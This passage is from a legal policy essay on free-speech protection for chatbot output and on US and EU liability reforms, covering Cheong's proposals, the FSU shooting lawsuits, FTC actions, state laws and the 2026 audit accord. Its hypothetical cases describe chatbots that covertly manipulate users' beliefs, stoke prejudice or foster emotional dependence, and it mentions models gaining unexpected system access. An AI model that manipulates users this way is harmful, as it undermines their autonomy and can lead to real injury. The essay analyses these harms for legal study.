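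Salib's opponents mostly argue from the rights of the audience. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper from a technology policy group, argues that the public has a right to encounter ideas and judge them, wherever the text came from. In March 2026 Daniel Lyons made the same point for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The case is a serious difficulty for Salib because the Court protected the recipients without relying on any rights of the foreign sender.

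*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) relies more on arguments about the speaker. It notes that the Supreme Court has long protected corporate speech, and argues that denying protection to AI content would ignore the human agency behind it.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, also thinks that the First Amendment protects developing and using chatbots. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* criticizes state proposals for blanket age checks, rigid time limits and forced lockouts. FIRE worries about private lawsuits too. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), submitted in *Garcia*, cites the group's earlier work on cases in which civil liability threatened free speech.

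But treating output as speech would not give companies immunity. In AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, Lyons explains that incitement, true threats and obscenity are unprotected even when a chatbot produces them. If a law targets the message of other output, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Laws rarely survive this test, which is called strict scrutiny. Lyons also notes that current doctrine protects computer-generated child pornography if it isn't obscene, and he thinks the Supreme Court should reconsider this because of AI.

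The listener argument seems better because the alternative gives government too much power. If AI output were entirely unprotected, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor. Cheong's 2024 draft gave the similar example of a state law that makes AI systems withhold information about abortion clinics. She thought both the companies and their users could challenge it. The protection Salib would leave in place might prevent the worst abuses, but people who rely on chatbots for political information would want stronger protection.

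Accepting that argument still leaves a lot of room for regulation. Instructions for making a pathogen are information, but few government interests are as compelling as preventing mass death.

### Cheong's "Human-Centered First Amendment"

Cheong also focuses on listeners, but she uses their rights to justify regulating AI companies. In her 2024 draft, she imagined that Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE, became popular in the United States and subtly persuaded its users to adopt "Chinese unity beliefs." If the government intervened, Baidu could claim to be exercising editorial judgment. Cheong replied that free speech exists so that people can form their own opinions, and that hidden manipulation defeats this purpose. She followed the legal scholar Helen Norton in defining manipulation as covert influence that benefits the speaker without the listener's awareness.

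She did not conclude that companies have no speech rights. Drawing on an earlier article of hers about social media algorithms, she proposed that the level of protection should depend on four things:

1. the kind of speech involved;
2. how far the company sets out to serve the public interest;
3. problems in the industry, such as concentrated power or discrimination;
4. the purpose and means of the regulation.

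She thought these factors favored regulating generative AI, since a few corporations dominate it and say they serve everyone. She compared such regulation to the rules on research with human subjects. The First Amendment strongly protects academic freedom, but researchers still need informed consent and approval from an ethics board.

Cheong developed the argument in a talk in Paris in February 2025, summarized in *Balancing Free Speech & Safety*, a post on the blog of CITP, her center at Princeton. She doubted that lawsuits like Garcia's would be enough. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the company foresaw the risk and that the chatbot's output directly caused the harm, and the company could argue that it took reasonable care and could not have predicted the particular case. She was also pessimistic about copying European rules against manipulation, because American companies might well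 defeat them on free speech grounds.

Cheong proposed reviving precedents about listeners instead. In *Island Trees School District v. Pico* (1982), the Supreme Court considered whether a school board could remove books from school libraries, and she cited it for students' right to receive information. She also cited cases about "captive audiences," people who cannot escape a speaker. She suggested that the public may already be captive because about seven companies dominate AI.

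These precedents are weaker than the argument needs. *Pico* concerned a public school board, and no single opinion on students' constitutional rights had a majority. The captive audience cases typically involve people who cannot avoid a message, such as residents with protesters outside their homes, whereas a ChatGPT user opens the app and can close it. Dependence on a chatbot may make leaving very hard, but that would have to be proved and would apply only to some users.

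Cheong makes this argument most fully in *Conversational AI and Human-Centered First Amendment* (*Michigan Technology Law Review*, 2026), which rejects tests that base protection on how far a company can control its AI's output or trace where it came from. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), asking whether a platform's moderation is still expressive if the owners leave the decisions to an AI. Cheong objects to such tests because a company can describe its safety guardrails and alignment training as editorial choices, and its constitutional protection would then vary with advances in engineering.

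This objection is strong because, under a control test, a company that learned to steer its model precisely would have a better argument against regulation, even though it would also be better able to prevent harm.

Cheong proposes to look instead at what kind of institution a company is and how it relates to its public. She distinguishes three kinds of autonomy:

| Kind of autonomy | Who has it |
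|---|---|
| Ideological | Institutions driven by a conviction |
| Associational | Communities that choose their own members |
| Organizational | Institutions that manage discourse without a particular viewpoint |

She puts most chatbot providers in the organizational category. A church needs freedom from government to express its beliefs, but a company that offers a general assistant to everyone has no comparable message to protect. She therefore concludes that legally requiring such a company to be transparent and mitigate harm does not burden its freedom of expression.

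Her approach allows regulation without declaring AI output worthless, and it explains why a religious group's chatbot might deserve more freedom to preach than ChatGPT does. But it has to overcome *Moody*, where the majority said social media companies engage in expression when they curate posts, even though they carry most of what users submit. A chatbot company could argue that it is at least as selective, since it trains the system that writes every answer. Companies could also announce a viewpoint to move into a more protected category.

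How well the argument works will probably depend on the duty. Courts already give governments more leeway to require factual disclosures in commerce, so a rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI has a good chance of surviving. A duty to respond to signs of suicide risk also seems defensible, because it has little to do with anyone's opinions. A ban on manipulating users' political beliefs would be much harder to defend, because officials would have to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation and might find it mainly in views they dislike.

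### The Florida State University shooting

These arguments now matter in lawsuits over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, alleging negligence, defective design and failure to warn, among other claims. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She also says OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to murder. Florida's attorney general has opened a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT.

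Others have sued since, including a survivor of the FSU shooting who filed a federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

OpenAI responded to Joshi that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has told the court OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. OpenAI has since asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

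The free speech defense is strongest against the claim that ChatGPT should not have answered. A student union's busy hours are ordinary information that thousands of people might want. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral answers to questions that did not obviously show murderous intent. If courts made companies pay whenever a criminal used an accurate answer, the companies would have to withhold much harmless information from everyone else.

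The defense is weaker against the claim that OpenAI should have noticed a pattern across the conversation and alerted someone. That duty would regulate what the company does when a user appears dangerous, without restricting ChatGPT's answers. Joshi would still have to prove that the messages together showed a recognizable threat, and a duty to report users to the police would raise privacy problems. OpenAI may also find it hard to defend itself by arguing that no employee read the messages. In *Bouck*, Meta said that software had reviewed its ads, and Seeborg did not let it plead ignorance on that basis.

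## What changes to the law do the authors propose, and would they work?

Cheong and colleagues attributed the weak results in their five cases partly to US law's heavy reliance on lawsuits after harm has occurred. They also pointed out that when Congress does set rules in advance, it usually writes a separate statute for each industry. They proposed a "Responsible AI Legal Framework" that combines new rights, safety regulation and changes to liability.

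The political scientist Robert Kagan calls the first feature "adversarial legalism." Judges work out the rules gradually by deciding disputes between individuals. They can fit a rule to the facts, and people with a grievance don't have to wait for an agency to act. But the victim has to pay for the case and prove it, and courts may not settle on a clear rule until years after the product is released. When an agency sets pollution limits in advance, nobody has to prove which factory made them ill.

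The second feature is clearest in privacy law. One federal statute covers health care providers, another banks, and a third children's data online. Civil rights laws also treat jobs, housing, education and public accommodations separately. Such laws can be precise, and are easier to pass because fewer people object. But a chatbot that tutors, comforts and translates doesn't belong to any one industry. Cheong and her co-authors gave the example of a mental health chatbot that sells its users' conversations, which the health privacy statute might not cover.

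The European Union's data protection law applies to nearly every industry, so regulators could act against chatbots without a chatbot statute. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy used the law to fine the companion app Replika €5 million, partly over age checks.

### Consumer protection

The United States does have one broad law of this kind, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. In 2023 the FTC settled with the online therapy company BetterHelp for $7.8 million over the sharing of users' mental health data. That case is similar to the example Cheong and her co-authors gave of a gap in the law.

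They described the FTC's $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019 and its 2023 investigation of OpenAI, but left consumer protection out of their table of outcomes. That may be because individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. But many states have similar laws that let individuals sue, and Megan Garcia's claim under Florida's law survived a motion to dismiss.

A row for consumer protection would have changed the analysis of SecretEdu, the free tutor that turned students against LGBTQIA+ people. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. If SecretEdu advertised itself as an ordinary tutor and hid its purpose, a regulator could stop the deception without proving that the tutor caused anyone to attack a parade. The people who were attacked might still get no money.

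Emotional dependence is harder to regulate as an unfair practice. An unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness said that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

The FTC's recent record is mixed. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots (PPC Land, *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*). Commissioner Mark Meador said that chatbots endorsing sexual exploitation and physical harm posed a threat "of a wholly new order" (The Washington Times, 2025). The FTC used the orders to gather information and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

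Three months later, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service whose subscribers could generate fake reviews. LexBlog reports that the FTC cited the Trump administration's AI policy. The Rytr case rested on the idea that a company can be responsible for supplying a tool that customers use to deceive others, which would also have helped Argumenta's victims. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* concluded that the agency had largely stopped acting against AI companies over what their products can do.

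The FTC still pursues false advertising about AI. DLA Piper (2026) counted three such cases between April 2025 and February 2026. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total for falsely claiming to offer an AI marketing service based on "active listening." This enforcement protects people who buy AI that doesn't work, but the authors were mostly worried about harm from AI that is too effective.

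State attorneys general have been more aggressive. Besides the eight that sued OpenAI in October 2026, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop the company from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thought other plaintiffs could follow the Florida suit and lawmakers could use it to decide what to prohibit.

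Forty attorneys general also intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy. They wanted any buyer to protect users' private conversations and objected that the company's limits on minors were voluntary, so a new owner could reverse them. The states' investigation had found potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

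The FTC may become an obstacle to state regulation. In a proposed policy statement, it warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A company that corrected a biased model to comply with state law could then face a federal complaint for doing so.

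### New rights

Most rights in the US Constitution are negative, which means they stop the government from doing things to people. Cheong and her co-authors wanted to add positive rights, which entitle people to things such as education, essential services or a part in democratic debate. Their models were Franklin Roosevelt's 1944 proposal for a Second Bill of Rights and the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding list of principles.

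A positive right to education would help the students who sued over FancyEdu only if it covered an expensive AI tutor as well as basic schooling. Amending the Constitution also requires approval from two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

The authors' second idea was to reconsider the state action doctrine, because large companies can now limit people's freedom through surveillance and biased output. Taken literally, this could backfire. The First Amendment stops the government from suppressing most hateful speech. If it bound OpenAI in the same way, a user could sue when ChatGPT refused to write a homophobic essay, and the safety training the authors want to encourage could become unconstitutional. Courts could avoid this by requiring companies to respect only some constitutional rights, such as equal protection, but the authors do not say which.

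The Supreme Court has also shown little interest in expanding the doctrine. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), it held that a private operator of public-access television channels was not bound by the First Amendment. The authors acknowledged that changing such an old doctrine would be difficult, though they called the change "indispensable."

Creating new rights by statute is much more realistic than amending the Constitution. Congress did this in the 1960s, when it extended the duty not to discriminate to restaurants, inns and employers. Cheong and her co-authors emphasized the role of research in changing the law. For example, Kenneth and Mamie Clark's "doll test" gave evidence that segregation damaged Black children's self-esteem and contributed to the 1954 ruling against segregated schools.

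For AI, they pointed to the legal scholar Nita Farahany's idea of "cognitive liberty," meaning a person's control over their own mental experiences. A statute that simply guaranteed this would be hard to apply, because teachers, advertisers and friends all change people's minds. A narrower rule, such as a ban on hiding a chatbot's political purpose from its users, would be easier to enforce and would cover SecretEdu.

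### Safety rules and the 2026 audit promises

Under the second part of the framework, companies would assess a system's likely effects before release and submit to outside audits, including audits of training data. They would monitor the system after release, and regulators would regularly revisit the rules. Requirements could differ for open and closed models, and for general and medical chatbots. Smaller developers would get grants and shared safety tools to help them keep up.

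An audit might well have caught SecretEdu. A tester could ask the tutor many questions about different groups and compare the answers, without knowing the company's intentions. MemoryMate is a harder case because Riley's obsession with the replica of an ex-partner developed over time. Only monitoring after release would reveal it, and that could mean examining intimate conversations. The authors don't discuss this loss of privacy. They also don't say who would pay for the audits, although higher costs could make a tutor like FancyEdu even less affordable for poor districts.

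The federal government has since chosen voluntary audits. In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and independent auditing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord "morally binding," but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

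SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January deadline, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

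This is much weaker than what Cheong and her co-authors wanted. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a lenient one, and it faces no stated penalty if the audit goes badly. The controls are also meant to stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways, so a chatbot could pass that test while encouraging prejudice or dependence. The accord covers only six companies, so the makers of small companion apps, the products most like MemoryMate, have made no such commitments.

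### State chatbot laws

States have passed binding rules, but most are narrow. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. Operators must also disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has a similar law on crisis protocols and reminders, which its attorney general enforces. Mills also lists a Connecticut law, SB 5.

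SB 243 comes close to the kind of statutory right that the authors considered most effective, because it sets specific requirements for companies. If MemoryMate had no crisis protocol, Riley's lawyers could point to a specific breach instead of arguing about what a careful designer would have done. They would still have to show that the breach caused Riley's injury. The law also wouldn't have required the company to close Riley's account when the family asked, and it doesn't require break reminders for adults.

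### Who would have to prove what?

The third part of the framework would make it easier to sue. The authors proposed strict liability, a presumption of causality, wider use of disparate impact, and an affirmative defense for companies that took due care. They did not explain in detail how these would work together, but the SecretEdu example gives some idea.

| Question | Product liability now | Under the proposals |
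|---|---|---|
| Was the tutor defective? | Victims must prove it | Victims probably must still prove it |
| Was the company at fault? | Often relevant to whether the design was defective | Victims need not prove it, but the company can escape by proving due care |
| Did the tutor cause the attacks? | Victims must prove it | The company must prove that it did not |
| Did the tutor harm one group more? | Rarely relevant | Victims could rely on unequal effects without proving intent |

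The presumption of causality would make the biggest difference. At present the victims must show that the attackers acted because of the tutor and not because of their families, friends or earlier beliefs. With the presumption, the company would have to show that the attacks would have happened anyway. It could produce records showing that the attackers had barely used the tutor, or evidence that they were violent before they started using it. It could also point out that nearly every student in town used SecretEdu and only a few attacked anyone, but this wouldn't prove what those few would have done without it.

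Cheong and her co-authors did not specify what a victim must show before a court applies the presumption, and that threshold would probably matter more than anything else in the liability rules. If it were enough to show that someone used a chatbot before committing a crime, companies could face lawsuits over a huge number of crimes they had nothing to do with.

Strict liability would add less than it seems. Most states already allow some product liability claims without proof of carelessness, although design defect cases often depend on whether the company could reasonably have chosen a safer design. In the SecretEdu scenario, the company is malicious, so the victims' main difficulty is proving that it caused their harm.

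The due-care defense nearly cancels strict liability. If a company can escape liability by proving it was careful, it is liable only when it was careless or can't prove it was careful. This is close to ordinary negligence with the burden of proof reversed. The reversal still helps victims, because the company has the test results and internal messages, and it would now lose when the evidence is missing or unclear. But if MemoryMate's maker had done everything reasonable, Riley would get nothing. True strict liability would make the company pay, and would give it a stronger reason to consider whether it should sell replicas of people's former partners at all.

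The authors wanted the defense to reward practices such as adversarial testing and thorough evaluation. They also mentioned following "industry best practices," which is risky if the whole industry is careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry didn't carry them. A good AI liability law would need to keep the principle that a common practice can still be negligent.

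### The European models

Cheong and her co-authors incorrectly wrote that the EU AI Liability Directive used strict liability, and Cheong repeated this in her 2024 dissertation. The directive was only a proposal, and the European Commission's 2022 draft kept liability based on fault but made it easier to connect the fault to the harm.

The draft's presumption was also narrower than the article suggests. Claimants would have had to show that the company was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had led to the damage. The court would then have presumed that the fault had caused the output. In the SecretEdu scenario, this would help the victims link the company's conduct to the tutor's prejudice, which is the easy part. They would still have to prove that the prejudice led to the attacks. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it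 saw no prospect of agreement.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is a better model. It imposes liability without fault, expressly covers software, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut the presumption. It can also avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. This defense is narrower than one based on having taken reasonable care, and member states may limit it.

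The directive covers medically recognized psychological harm, so Riley would have a good chance even without the physical injury. It does not cover discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own. People injured at the parade would benefit from its rule that a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because someone else contributed to the harm. But under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so SecretEdu could argue, much as it could in the United States, that the victims are really complaining about ideas.

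### The retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact lets people challenge a neutral rule because of its unequal results. In a typical employment case, the worker shows that a practice excludes one group more than others, and the employer must then show that it is necessary for the job. Cheong and her co-authors thought this approach could address unintended bias. They cited as a precedent the Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over algorithms that determined who saw housing ads. But a settlement doesn't bind courts, and Meta's penalty was only $115,054.

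Federal support has since fallen sharply. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules applying the theory to organizations that receive federal money. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the president can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue, as Derek Mobley has done over Workday's hiring software.

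Extending disparate impact to chatbots would require new legislation and a new way to measure harm. A court can compare how often a hiring tool accepts people from each group, but a tutor's biased conversations don't produce a similar result to count. Disparate impact also isn't the natural theory for SecretEdu, since the company wanted to harm one group. It would be more useful against a company that meant no harm but whose tutor taught some students worse, because test scores might show the difference.

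### Objections

Critics warn that rules made too early will be wrong or soon out of date. Some evidence supports them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House report on AI, according to Duball. Cheong and her co-authors replied that waiting also harms people, and that regulators could update flexible rules. Their reply is stronger for liability than for detailed technical standards, because what a duty of reasonable care requires changes as better precautions become available. Companies may also benefit from clearer law. Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and cited uncertainty about which laws apply to chatbots.

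Another worry is regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves and burden their competitors. The authors proposed subsidizing smaller developers and involving policymakers, experts and ethicists in writing the rules. The subsidies would help, but inviting more people doesn't stop the best-funded participants from dominating. Cheong became more cautious about this in her dissertation, which studied how South Korea's government and industry jointly regulate online news and web comics. She concluded that governments should choose carefully whom to involve, and that sharing responsibility can leave nobody accountable.

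Free speech is a more serious obstacle, and the article doesn't explain how its proposed duties would survive a First Amendment challenge. Cheong's 2026 article on the subject is partly an attempt to fill that gap. A presumption that a chatbot's opinions caused violence would be especially hard to defend, because it could make companies avoid controversial subjects.

The authors have no real answer to the complaint that the framework lacks detail. They named no agency, set no penalties, estimated no costs, and did not say which companies would be large enough to need an audit. They presented the liability ideas only as "potential directions." That is reasonable for an academic article, but it means nobody can yet test whether the benefits would exceed the costs.

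In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a more specific proposal, the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. The Act would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, which OpenAI has raised as one of its defenses in the Florida State University cases. A year later, Duball described Congress as still at an impasse over AI legislation.

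The White House's March 2026 framework for legislation would instead prevent states from holding developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models." Tran (2026) argued in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that a specific duty like SB 243's crisis protocol would probably survive such a law. Broader duties, such as adapting safeguards as users' behavior changes, would be more vulnerable, because a company could argue that the state was really punishing it for what users did.

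SecretEdu's lawyers would make that argument, since the students who attacked the parade broke the law themselves. The victims would reply that they were suing over the tutor's design. If a court disagreed, they would lose before the presumption of causality could help them. Riley would be in a better position, because MemoryMate harmed its own user and no third party committed a crime.
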